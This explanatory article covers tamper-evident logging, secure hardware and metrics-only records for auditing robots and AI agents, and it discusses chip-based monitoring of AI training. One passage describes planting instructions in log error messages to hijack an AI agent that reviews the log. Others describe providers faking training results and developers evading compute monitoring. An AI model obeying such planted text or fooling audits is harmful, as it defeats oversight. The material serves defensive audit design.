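# Hardware-protected logs and signed metrics for auditing autonomous systems

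## How a tamper-evident log works and what secure hardware adds

A tamper-evident log is an append-only record of events, which means that software can add entries but nobody can change or remove an old one without detection. Autonomous systems, such as robots, automated vehicles and AI agents, choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. They can keep tamper-evident logs of their own behaviour so that an outsider can check afterwards what they did. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording the runs of AI agents, traces the methods to earlier work by Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes together to timestamp documents. It also points to Certificate Transparency, a public register of website certificates that brought append-only logs to internet scale.

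Suppose a warehouse robot passes a worker at full speed with 40 centimetres to spare. An auditor must judge whether the robot behaved correctly, and the only records are files that the operator's own computer wrote. The operator, the firm that runs the robot, would like those files to look good, and the manufacturer might too, since its braking software may be at fault. So the auditor has to plan for an attacker, who may well be the operator, with full control of the robot's computer and the ability to rewrite any file, replace the logging program and restore old backups.

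Who should set up the trusted parts of a system depends on whether the auditor suspects an intruder or the owner. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes a well-meaning owner whose software an intruder has taken over from an owner who gives the malicious instructions. A well-meaning owner can set up the trusted parts himself. If the owner is malicious, a third party such as the hardware's manufacturer has to supply the parts the auditor will trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that an existing service, Amazon's CloudTrail, protects cloud logs with digests but requires trust in Amazon as the operator, and that this assumption fails once the operator is a party to the dispute.

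### Three records and a chain

A hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two different inputs that share one. The holder of a private key can make a digital signature on data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A message authentication code (MAC) is similar but uses one secret key for both making and checking. MACs are much faster, but an auditor who can check one could also have forged it, so it is weaker evidence in a dispute.

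Say the robot wrote three safety records around the near miss:

- r₁: 14:02:07, speed 1.6 m/s, nearest person 3.1 m
- r₂: 14:02:09, speed 1.6 m/s, nearest person 0.4 m
- r₃: 14:02:10, emergency stop, code 17 (manual button)

The last line is the damaging one because it means a person stopped the robot instead of the robot stopping itself. A full record would also keep the camera frames and laser scans from which the software computed the distances.

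The computer hashes each record together with the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The sign ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The hashes form a hash chain: h₃ is computed from h₂, and h₂ from h₁, so h₃ depends on all three records. After each record, a security chip in the robot raises its counter by one and signs the counter value together with the latest hash, producing signatures over (1, h₁), (2, h₂) and (3, h₃).

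### Four ways to falsify the log

The operator might edit r₂, changing 0.4 m to 1.4 m. The stored h₂ then no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the break. But a forger who also recomputes h₂ and h₃ produces a chain as consistent as the true one. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents, states that the chain in its own log detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and its verifier. In the robot, the chip's signature guards against such a rewrite. The forger has a signature over (3, h₃) but needs one over (3, h₃′), where h₃′ is the recomputed value, and the chip will not sign for number 3 again.

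The forger could rewrite the three old records, add a harmless fourth, and have the chip sign (4, h₄′). A chip that keeps only a counter can't detect that h₄′ was computed from altered records. Chun and colleagues deal with this by keeping the running hash inside the trusted module, which computes each new value from its own last one. (Their interface also has an operation that skips ahead from a hash the host supplies. An audit log would have to do without it, because it breaks the link to earlier history.) *TrInc*, by Levin, Douceur and colleagues, keeps only a counter and a key in the hardware and leaves the log on the ordinary disk, so the auditor has to demand the signature for every number. The old signature over (2, h₂) contradicts the forged second record, and if the forger withholds it, the auditor can see that number 2 is missing.

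Deleting records from the end of the log is easier than editing them. The operator can delete r₃ and its signature, leaving two genuine records, a valid chain and a valid signature over (2, h₂). This works because, as *BioFirewall* explains, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The auditor therefore sends the chip a nonce, a random number never used before, and asks it to sign the nonce together with the current counter value. The signed reply contains the counter value 3, and the nonce shows that the chip produced the reply after the auditor's request. An auditor who has only two records then knows that one is missing.

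Suppose next that the operator restores a backup from 14:02:08, when the log held only r₁, and lets the robot add new, uneventful records. If the key and the entry count were stored on the same disk, the resulting log would show no sign of tampering. But restoring the backup does not reset the chip's counter. It remains at 3, so the new records are numbered 4 and 5, and the only genuine records the operator can produce for 2 and 3 are the ones he wanted to remove. The whole defence depends on this monotonic counter, which the hardware allows only to increase. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), which is about safely restoring earlier states of cloud applications, lists a counter that nobody can decrement or reset among its basic assumptions.

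If the battery dies after the chip has raised its counter but before the computer has saved the signature, the log will have a gap in its numbering that looks like tampering. Levin and colleagues therefore have the chip keep its most recent signatures, perhaps ten, in a queue so that the computer can recover the missing one after a restart.

The fourth trick needs two auditors, say a safety regulator and an insurer. The operator shows the regulator the true r₃ and gives the insurer a log with a milder one. Researchers call this equivocation, or a split view. Each log is internally consistent, and a plain signing key could sign both, so neither auditor would see a fault. The chip, however, signs only one hash under number 3, so one of the logs must lack a valid signature, and the auditor who receives it can detect this without speaking to the other. Both auditors must know which chip belongs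 to the robot, because an operator with a spare chip could use it to keep a second history. Chun and colleagues make the module's key part of the machine's identity for this reason.

### Witnesses outside the machine

The other way to hold an operator to one history is to give the latest hash to an outside party, such as a regulator, the manufacturer or another machine. Fixing the hash with an outside party or in secure hardware is called anchoring. In *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023), each device sends the hash and time of every log entry to a trusted notary. At a set interval, such as every hour, the notary combines them into a hash tree and publishes the value at its top. The notary keeps about 8 KB per device per hour, enough to locate tampering to within a fraction of a second. Another machine that interacted with the device, such as a door that a robot passed through,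 can request a receipt showing that the device logged the encounter. The receipt remains valid even if somebody destroys the device's log.

Such trees are variants of the Merkle tree. Its leaves are the hashes of the entries, and each node above them is the hash of the two nodes below it, so changing any entry changes the root, the hash at the top. If the log had a fourth record, r₄, the operator could prove that r₃ is in the log by giving the auditor r₃, the hash of r₄ and the hash that covers r₁ and r₂. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that, for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event is in the log, while the paper's prototype returned 3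 KB. The paper's tree also gives short proofs that the log under a newer root contains everything in the log under an older one. A logger that has rolled back its history cannot produce such a proof.

A root prevents a split view only if readers compare roots. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), on hardware benchmarks, makes this point and proposes adding a witness's signature, which works unless the witness colludes. Crosby and Wallach would have clients send every signed root to auditors immediately, and they warn that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

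| What the operator does | Hash chain alone | Chip's signed counter | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a record | Exposes it only if the forger leaves the later hashes alone | Exposes it | Exposes it if the witness already had a hash covering that record |
| Cuts off the last record | Misses it | Exposes it when the auditor asks for a fresh signature | Exposes it if the last hash had reached the witness |
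| Restores an old copy | Misses it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the witness holds a hash newer than the copy |
| Shows two auditors different logs | Misses it | Exposes it if both check the same chip | Exposes it if both consult the witness |

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on proofs and auditing or on trusted hardware. Crosby and Wallach prefer proofs and auditing because trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it. Koisser and Sadeghi add that fleets of devices are often too varied for special hardware. Levin and colleagues favor hardware because, without it, participants have to check with one another that they were all told the same thing. In PeerReview, an accountability system that relies on witnesses, the traffic from these checks grows with the square of the number of witnesses, and a trusted chip removes most of it.

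I expect a robot's need for secure hardware to depend on its network connection, since a witness can vouch only for records that reached it. Records written since the last contact depend on the robot alone. Forward security gives them some protection, because someone who steals today's key cannot use it to forge yesterday's entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to achieve this on an untrusted machine with little computation, by replacing the key as the log grows. The method protects records written before a break-in. It does little against an operator who held the first key from the start, which is the reason to use a chip that never releases its key to anyone.

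### What each kind of hardware stores and computes

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and counters and signs data without releasing the keys. It can be very simple. The device in *TrInc* doesn't need to observe the state of the computer it serves, could plug into a USB port, and prevents equivocation even when the attacker has administrator rights on the machine. Levin and colleagues also show that such a device can't be made much simpler. A module that must sign n messages in sequence needs at least log₂ n bits of memory, because with fewer it would have to return to an earlier state, where it would have no record of what it had signed since. For a million records, that is 20 bits, plus the key.

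A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standard security chip, common in PCs, used to record which software a computer has loaded. It holds hashes of programs and settings, called measurements, in registers that software can change only by an operation called extend. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that extend is a one-way hash, so software cannot remove a measurement afterwards. This works like the hash chain in a log, but with programs instead of safety records. A TPM also has some permanent storage, and *NV Indexes* lists a counter and an extend-only value among the forms this can take. The log itself is stored outside the TPM. Arthur and Challener write in *Auditing TPM Commands* that when a TPM audits its own commands, the host computer keeps the log and the TPM keeps a digest, which it signs for an auditor on request.

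A hardware security module (HSM) does the same job as a secure element on a larger scale. It is typically a plug-in card or a separate box, though carmakers build small ones into control units. It generates and stores many keys and handles large volumes of encryption and signing. Some models erase the keys when they detect an intrusion.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's own operating system. Unlike the chips above, it can run an ordinary program of some size, so the logging software itself can run inside it, reading the incoming records and computing the chain, though this increases the amount of code that must be trusted. A TEE also usually leaves its saved data on the host's disk, where the host can replace it with an older copy, so it still needs a monotonic counter.

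Even with these protections, the log can still be altered or destroyed, so it is not tamper-proof. The operator can wipe the disk or crush the robot, and Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a hostile logger from destroying records it holds. The chip has to meet a stricter standard than the log because anyone who steals its key can sign anything. Physically extracting the key is expensive but possible.

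### Four questions for the auditor

Valid signatures on a robot's log show an auditor that no one has altered the record since it was signed, because they prove that the chip's key signed exactly those bytes. They don't show whether anything is missing, whether the measurement was true, or which software wrote the record. Those questions concern what happened before the bytes reached the chip.

Completeness means that the log contains every event it should. The counter exposes the loss of any record that once had a number, but an event that the software never passed to the chip has no number and leaves no gap in the numbering. If the attacker paused the logging program from 14:02:08 until 14:02:12, the chain would continue unbroken from r₁ to the next record. Requiring the robot to write a record every second would make the pause visible, provided the auditor can trust the clock.

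The chip signs a reading of 0.4 m or 4.0 m without checking whether it is true. A false reading from a dirty or badly calibrated sensor, or from a program that reports false values, still gets a valid signature. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which John Kelsey, who designed one of the early schemes with Bruce Schneier, says that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. Some measurements can be checked independently. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, the claims are results of computations, so a reader can test a reported matrix product and catch a false one with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, where k sets the strength of the test. But nobody can rerun the two seconds in which the robot passed the worker, so the auditor needs a second source, such as a ceiling camera or another robot's log.

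The signature also identifies only the chip, not the program that called it. To identify the program, the auditor needs remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running. An outside party can check this statement against a list of approved versions. A TPM produces one by signing the values in its registers. The statement describes the machine only at the time of signing, so an operator who reinstalls the approved software before the auditor arrives will pass. For the attestation to cover the near miss, the robot must have obtained it during the run in which it wrote r₁ to r₃ and linked it to those entries.

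## What a metrics-only record keeps, what it leaves out, and why

A metrics-only record is a log entry that holds numbers, event codes and times, but not the sensor data, text or files that software computed them from. The warehouse robot's three safety records are metrics-only. A full record would also keep the robot's frames and scans, or an AI agent's prompts, messages, tool calls and outputs. The hash chain and the chip's signature protect both kinds equally well, but the two differ in what an auditor can learn from an entry after confirming that it is genuine.

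### One entry, field by field

The robot's second record gave a time, a speed and a distance. A complete entry for the same moment might look like this:

| Field | Value | Bytes | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and 14:02:09 | 8 | Places the event, if the clock is right |
| Counter | 2 | 8 | Exposes missing entries |
| Software version | Hash of the program | 32 | Names the program that claims to have written the entry |
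| Minimum distance to a person | 0.4 m | 2 | Allows comparison with the safety limit |
| Speed | 1.6 m/s | 2 | Allows comparison with the speed limit |
| Stop flag | 0 (still moving) | 1 | Shows whether the robot had stopped |
| Rule triggered | 12 (person closer than 0.5 m) | 2 | Shows which safety rule the software applied |
| Previous hash | h₁ | 32 | Links the entry to the one before |
| Chip's signature | Signature over (2, h₂) | 64 | Fixes the entry under its number |

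These fields take up 151 bytes, and the robot's serial number and some formatting bring the entry to roughly 200. Each number also needs a written definition. For example, a logged distance of 0.4 m to a worker means the robot touched the worker if the software measures from the centre of a robot 0.8 m wide. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this by hashing each field's definition, including its unit, and citing the hash in the log, so that nobody can change a number's meaning unnoticed.

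The system records the state of cloud services for automated monitoring. Its records average 18 bytes, compared with 512 bytes in JSON, the usual text format. Most of the saving comes from not repeating the field names. The system signs records in batches, so the header and signature add only about half a byte per record in a batch of 256. None of this discards any facts, so a small record isn't necessarily lossy, and the robot's entry is lossy because the software discarded the frames.

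### Why designers leave the content out

If the robot's cameras and laser scanners produce 50 MB of data a second around the clock, the full record grows by 4.32 TB a day. A metrics-only record with one 200-byte entry a second grows by 17.3 MB a day, which is 250,000 times less. Even if the sensor data were compressed fifty-fold, it would still be 5,000 times larger than the metrics. He and Yu quote a price of $0.50 per gigabyte for feeding logs into one cloud service. At that price, one robot's uncompressed full record would cost $2,160 a day, and its metrics less than a cent. Uploading the full record would also take a constant 400 Mbit/s of bandwidth.

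The security chip's speed limits how many entries the robot can sign each second but not how long they can be, because the chip signs a fixed-length hash however large the content is. Length does matter if the protected hardware has to read the data itself, for instance to compute the distance independently of the main computer.

Privacy would be a reason to omit the frames even if storage were free. A camera that records every near miss also records workers' breaks, conversations and mistakes. The data minimisation principle in European data protection law allows an organisation to process only the personal data its purpose requires. Full records can also reveal business secrets, since a robot's scans show the layout of a customer's warehouse and an AI agent's messages may include source code or contracts. Apple, for example, lets its Private Cloud Compute servers export only approved logs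 and metrics.

The content of a log can endanger the system that wrote it, because an agent's tool calls often carry passwords and access tokens. Researchers have measured how often these leak into logs. In *Proteus*, a design for private logs on phones, Goutam, Kippen and colleagues (2026) describe app developers' similar habit of logging complete web addresses with secret tokens still in them. An outsider can also use free text to attack an AI agent that examines the log, by planting instructions in an error message that the agent may obey. Partly for this reason, He and Yu keep free text out of the main log. None of the 50 such attacks they tried on each version of their system succeeded.

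### Two near misses with the same numbers

The three records from the warehouse (3.1 m, then 0.4 m, then a manual stop) fit at least two histories. In both, the nearest person at 14:02:07 is a packer at a bench, 3.1 m to one side. In one history, a second worker is standing in the aisle in plain view, and the detection software misclassifies her as a stack of boxes until the robot is 0.4 m away. In the other, she steps out from behind a rack at 14:02:09, right beside the robot, and no software could have detected her earlier.

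The two histories look the same because the distance field holds the distance to the nearest person *the software has detected*, so the worker doesn't affect the number until the software detects her. A regulator would raise a late detection with the manufacturer, but a blind corner with the operator, who let robots drive past it at 1.6 m/s. Two seconds of sensor data, about 100 MB, would probably show which history happened.

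A designer could add a field for the nearest object of any kind, which might separate these two histories, but some other pair would still share the same numbers. He and Yu prove a general version of this. Let R be the rule that turns a stream of events E into what the log retains. If R(E) is enough to answer every yes-or-no question about E correctly, then R must give different results for different streams. Suppose two different streams, E₁ and E₂, had R(E₁) = R(E₂), and someone asked whether the stream was E₁. The right answer is yes for one and no for the other, but the retained data are identical, so any method of answering gets one wrong.

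The theorem covers every conceivable question, but an auditor needs to answer only some of them. If the rule is that the robot must not exceed 1 m/s within a metre of a person, the entry for 14:02:09 shows a violation and the auditor doesn't need the video. A metrics-only record can work well for questions its designers foresaw.

The choice of metric affects which events the record keeps. If a robot keeps an average distance of 5 m from people, one second at 0.4 m lowers the daily average by about a twentieth of a millimetre. A daily minimum records the 0.4 m approach but doesn't show whether there was one near miss or fifty, so the log also needs a count of near misses.

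Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied which numbers software developers choose to log. They examined 85 projects on GitHub and found 5,733 calls to libraries for what the field calls responsible AI. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the calls and fairness for 2.1%. Yet the developers did not log the measures an auditor would want. Foalem and colleagues recommend logging three kinds:

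- fairness measures, for groups and for individuals;
- epsilon and delta, which limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data;
- SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that led to it.

Only 22 practitioners, 0.8% of those approached, replied to a survey about the proposal. They confirmed that the metrics were relevant. Such a small group of volunteers can suggest improvements to the list, but their answers are weak evidence of what the profession would accept.

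Any such list of metrics is also chosen before anyone knows which failures the log will be needed to explain. Suppose the manufacturer discovers in December that its software misjudges the distance to people who are crouching. If it had kept the frames, it could recompute the whole year's distances. Otherwise, it can only add a warning to the log that any of the old distances may be wrong.

A dishonest program is harder still to audit, because the chip gives its invented numbers valid signatures. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular task). The provider could skip some of the training and submit a plausible table of results. The auditor in their system therefore loads a saved state of the model, repeats selected training steps and compares the results with the reported ones. In a test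 on a 7-billion-parameter model, a random check of this kind exposed a false number. The method works only because the provider has to keep a full record, including the saved states and the training data.

### Ways to keep content without publishing it

A commitment fixes the content of a frame without putting the frame in the log. The robot picks a random value ω and computes

c = H(content ‖ ω)

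The robot hashes the content together with a random value ω, writes the resulting hash c into the log entry, and stores the content and ω elsewhere. If a dispute arises, the operator gives both to the auditor, who recomputes the hash. The operator cannot find different content that gives the same c, and a reader without ω cannot use c to test guesses about the content. Xia and colleagues use a fresh 256-bit ω for every training step. If the robot makes a separate commitment for each frame, the operator can disclose two seconds of video and keep the rest of the day's footage private.

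Someone still has to store the frames, and if the operator claims to have lost them, the hash is useless to the auditor. The audit rules must therefore penalize missing content. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

With encryption, the operator can hand over the content immediately and withhold only the key, perhaps leaving it with a third party. *Proteus* also lets an investigator connect events without learning whom they concern. When an app logs an email address, the phone replaces it with a keyed hash, which is the same every time that address appears, and encrypts the hash under a key that changes daily. An investigator who receives the daily keys can tell that forty login attempts used the same address, but can't see the address itself because the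 hashing key never leaves the phone. The phone can grant access to logs from a chosen date up to the present. It then changes its root key so that the investigator can't decrypt later logs.

On 30.3 million log entries, the method increased the log's size by 2.41%, and on real phones it took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per message. Goutam and colleagues had to simulate the hardware secret that the scheme depends on, because Android offered apps no stable way to use the real one. Times and message lengths remain visible, and a thief who extracts the hashing key can hash a list of known addresses and look for matches.

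Saving content only when something happens takes less storage. The robot could hold the last 30 seconds of sensor data in a 1.5 GB buffer and save it whenever the distance falls below 0.5 m. He and Yu treat diagnostic text similarly, keeping it on the local machine until a component changes state or breaks a rule. Crash recorders in cars also save data around a triggering event, and the law specifies which data. But the robot's trigger depends on the same detector as its metrics, so the robot saves nothing if it brushes past a worker it never detects.

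### Random full samples

Random sampling avoids this dependence on the detector. Let the robot divide its day into one-second intervals and keep all the sensor data for each interval with probability p, independently of the others. If a fault affects m intervals, the sample misses any one of them with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of capturing at least one is therefore

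P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 1%, each day the robot stores about 43 GB and a reviewer has about 14 minutes of material to watch. A fault that affects 100 intervals has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that affects 300 has a 95% chance. A near miss that lasts one second has a 1% chance. The formula does not account for the possibility that the reviewer sees a fault but fails to recognise it.

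*SciCheck* (2026) tested similar arithmetic on forged training runs, in which the forger had skipped part of the computation and the verifier repeated ten random segments. If a tenth of a run is fake, the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs will pass. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed, and *SciCheck* attributes the excess to unlucky draws. When half of a run was fake, none passed. Even moderate odds of detection may discourage cheating, since a single detection permanently destroys a client's trust, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues about auditing the providers of AI services.

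Sampling is likely to miss rare events. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on checking the computations behind language models' answers, puts the chance of catching one corrupted part among 161 with three samples at 1.9%. Repeated audits improve the odds if the corruption persists, but the robot passes the worker only once. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that the number of checks needed to catch m altered units among N grows in proportion to N/m. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks in the compressed format the paper examines, and an auditor would need to check 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered block.

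The formula also assumes that the system cannot predict the sample. A program that could predict which seconds the robot would keep might behave well only during those. In *ReplayAudit*'s reference design, the provider seals the complete log before the draw. The auditor then derives the sample from the log's final hash and a random number that a public service publishes after the sealing. A robot that followed this method would commit to every interval, hold a day's content until the draw, and then delete the unselected 99%. If the robot cannot store the day's 4.32 TB, its secure chip could instead make a secret draw at the end of each second, after receiving the hash of that second's data.

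Metrics can help an auditor decide where to sample. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual their reported figures were and checked the top group more often. That group contained 9 of 15 steps in which the provider had used a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which it had skipped an update. In two tests with wrong learning rates, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the top group contained none of the skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real auditor would not have. For the robot's auditor, extra samples around small distances will likewise find more of the near misses that the software detected, but none of the ones it overlooked.

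### Snapshots of AI chips

Shavit's proposal combines commitments with random sampling to check whether a developer has done a forbidden large training run. The developer does not want to show anyone its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip holds a portion of them, and their values change with every training step.

The chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip at random moments, copies its portion of the weights to the developer's storage and hashes them. The timing is random because the developer could otherwise load false weights just before each snapshot. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write, or the chip signs it and sends it to a trusted server. Later, an inspector picks chips at random and reads their hashes. The developer then has to produce matching weights and a training transcript containing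 the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides repeat parts of the training to test whether the transcript leads to those weights.

Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector would have to examine if the developer owns 100,000 and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Catching a training run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days with 90% probability would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Catching one some thirty times larger would take only 771, because it occupies more chips for longer and leaves more snapshots to find. The plan has two main difficulties. There is no simple way for the firmware to distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. And an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors must also look for physical damage.

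*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes these snapshots in a wider proposal for hardware that lets AI developers prove claims about how they use their chips. Petrie and Aarne consider snapshots fairly simple to build, but think they would substantially reduce confidentiality and take a lot of skilled engineers' time. To limit the loss of confidentiality, the developer could keep the logs on site for use only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or the regulator could receive them after a delay.

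Petrie and Aarne also estimate that a log of every operation would grow by about 10 KB a second for each chip, or 1 GB a second for 100,000 chips working on one task. A running count of operations would be enough to check a limit on total computation, and for a million sources it would take up about 30 MB. That count is a metrics-only record, and it would show total computation without revealing the model. All of this remains a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on the chip as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years.

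### Personal data in numbers and hashes

A log without images can still identify people. Anyone with the shift roster can probably work out who pressed the stop button at 14:02:10. *Elastic Pathing* (2014) describes a method for reconstructing a car's route from its starting point and speed readings. The method stretches and compresses the speed trace to fit possible roads, matching the car's stops with junctions on the map.

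Hashes can also reveal people's identities when there are few possible inputs. If the log holds the plain hash of a four-digit badge number, a reader can hash all 10,000 numbers and see which one matches. The random value in a commitment prevents this as long as that value stays secret.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data corrected and erased, but an append-only log is designed to prevent both. Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) describes blockchains as conflicting with these rights (Articles 16 and 17) and with the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation (Article 5). A blockchain is an append-only log that many parties share, but a robot's private log raises much the same problem.

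In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The EDPB acknowledges that blockchains have no standard process for deletion, but it requires whoever is responsible for the data to make erasure and correction possible.

Engineers usually propose handling erasure requests by deleting encryption keys. The operator encrypts each person's data under a separate key, stores the encrypted data outside the log, and enters only a commitment, made with a random value, in the log's hash chain. When a worker asks for erasure, the operator destroys that worker's key and random value. The hashes don't change, so the chain still verifies.

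Whether this counts as erasure in law is less certain. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that, under the guidance, deleting a key protects the data only until someone breaks the encryption, and even a salted hash is personal data. National Law Review reported that, under the draft, erasure may require deleting parts of the chain or making the data anonymous. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes in the final text. The boundary between personal and anonymous data may still move, because the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation have only just gone out for consultation, according to MLex's *Guidelines on anonymization, AI web scraping, blockchain adopted by EDPB* (2026).

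Key deletion also lets the operator destroy evidence in a way that looks legitimate. A sensible log would record every deletion, and someone other than the operator would hold the keys to any disputed footage.

### When the numbers are enough

The best argument for metrics-only records is that people will keep them. The robot's metrics come to about 6 GB a year, so a memory card could hold the metrics from its whole working life, and the operator could give copies to the regulator, the insurer and the trade union without showing anyone's face. A firm that finds full records too expensive or too intrusive will delete them after a week, so an auditor who arrives after a month will have nothing to check. Many safety rules are also numerical, and an auditor needs only a true number to check those.

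Full records are better than metrics alone for finding causes, which may include things nobody thought to measure. They let an auditor recompute the metrics, detect a program that fabricates them, and apply newer detectors to past near misses. Full records matter even more for AI agents, because the harm agents do often lies in the wording of what they write. An entry that reads "email sent, 412 words, no rule triggered" could describe a legitimate invoice or a fraudulent email.

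For the robot, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the metrics for years and the encrypted frames for a few weeks, with commitments to the frames in the log. Frames selected by a trigger or a random draw would be kept longer. The few weeks matter most for a worker the robot never detected, since the frames will survive only if she reports the incident before the operator deletes them.

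## Secure chips that hold the logging key: from the iButton to the TPM

Anyone who obtains the warehouse robot's logging key can write a false log that passes every check. Engineers can change the key so often that a thief gets only the newest one, or they can keep it in a chip that never releases it. Cryptographers worked out how to change the key this way in the 1990s, and hardware designers then looked for a safe place to store it.

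### A new key for every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that keeps a log and only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. An attacker may one day take over the machine. In a robot audit, the machine is the robot and the trusted computer is a regulator's server.

The robot starts by choosing a random secret, A₀. It encrypts A₀ so that only the server can read it, signs the message, sends it, and writes a copy as entry 0. The robot also logs the server's signed reply. If no reply comes before a deadline, the robot records an abnormal closure and closes the log. Without this exchange, an attacker could later delete the whole log and claim that the robot had never started one.

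For each entry j, the robot holds a secret Aⱼ and does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key from the secret and the type of entry, Kⱼ = H(type ‖ Aⱼ), and encrypts the record with it.
2. It extends the hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ encrypted record ‖ type).
3. It computes a message authentication code (MAC) on Yⱼ with Aⱼ as the key, and writes the type, the encrypted record, Yⱼ and the MAC to the log.
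4. It computes the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

The hashes in steps 1 and 4 also include fixed labels, so that the two uses of Aⱼ give unrelated results.

Suppose the robot protected records r₁ to r₃ with A₁ to A₃, and an intruder takes it over at 14:02:12 and finds A₄ in its memory. To replace r₃, he needs a valid MAC made with A₃, and he can recover A₃ from A₄ only by reversing the hash function. He can't read r₃ either, because its encryption key also came from A₃. But he can compute every later secret from A₄, so he can write whatever he likes from then on. Schneier and Kelsey see no way to prevent this, since the attacker controls what the machine logs. An intruder who arrives while the robot is still writing r₃, before step 4, also gets A₃ and can alter that entry.

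The server kept A₀, so it can recompute every secret. Because each Yⱼ depends on all the entries before it, the server needs to check only the chain and the last MAC. It can also let an auditor read part of the log by sending her Kⱼ for some entries, such as near misses, but not for entries about staff. Kⱼ doesn't reveal Aⱼ, so she can't use it to forge an entry. If she requests a staff entry but labels it a near miss, the server computes a key that won't decrypt it.

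The robot finishes a log by writing a closing entry and erasing its last secret. After that, nobody can shorten or extend the log unnoticed. While the log is still open, an intruder could remove r₃ and switch the robot off, making it look as if the battery had died. Van der Veeken (2018) studied small devices that work unattended for long periods, such as military robots, in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*. He distinguishes truncation attacks, which remove the newest entries, from crash attacks, which exploit the damage that a crash normally does to a log. He finds the earlier schemes he reviews vulnerable to crash attacks. His two designs protect the last entry, one by sealing it and the other by scattering entries through the file so that an attacker can't tell which is the newest.

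### A trusted clock in a steel case

The iButton is a chip in a coin-sized steel case, and one version could run small Java programs. In *Secure Audit Logging with Tamper-Resistant Hardware*, Chong, Peng and Hartel (2003) used it to run Schneier and Kelsey's protocol. They wanted to record what customers did with digital content, such as music, after buying it. The customer being audited also owned the computer, so the computer could not be trusted with the secret A₀, and the iButton held it instead.

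The iButton also made it possible to log offline, because the logging computer always has a small trusted machine attached to it. In the original protocol, the logging computer must exchange messages with a trusted machine before the log is fully established. Schneier and Kelsey had suggested ways to do this without a network connection, including sending diskettes by courier and reading about 22 digits aloud over the telephone.

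Chong and colleagues' other improvement was to use time stamps that the computer's owner could not forge, which gave them more ways to detect fraud. Otherwise, an owner can set the computer's clock back, write an entry and set the clock forward again. On the robot, an unforgeable stamp would stop the operator from inventing a harmless record in the evening and dating it 14:02:09. But the stamp only shows when the chip received the record, so a dishonest program could still hold a record back and alter it before passing it on.

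### From a separate chip to a part of the processor

A robot that shuts down every night must save its current secret somewhere. If it saves the secret on an ordinary disk, anyone who copies the disk on Monday night can forge Tuesday's entries. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can seal the secret, which means encrypting it under a key that never leaves the chip, so only that TPM can recover it.

In 2014, Sinha and others published a logger built on TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard. According to *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), it divides the log into blocks and chains the entries within each block. It also chains the first entries of successive blocks, so that nobody can reorder the blocks, and has the TPM seal each block when the next one begins. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021), which presents a design that needs no secure hardware, reports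 that the TPM logger works offline, restarts without help, and uses a monotonic counter to expose any old sealed file that an attacker puts back.

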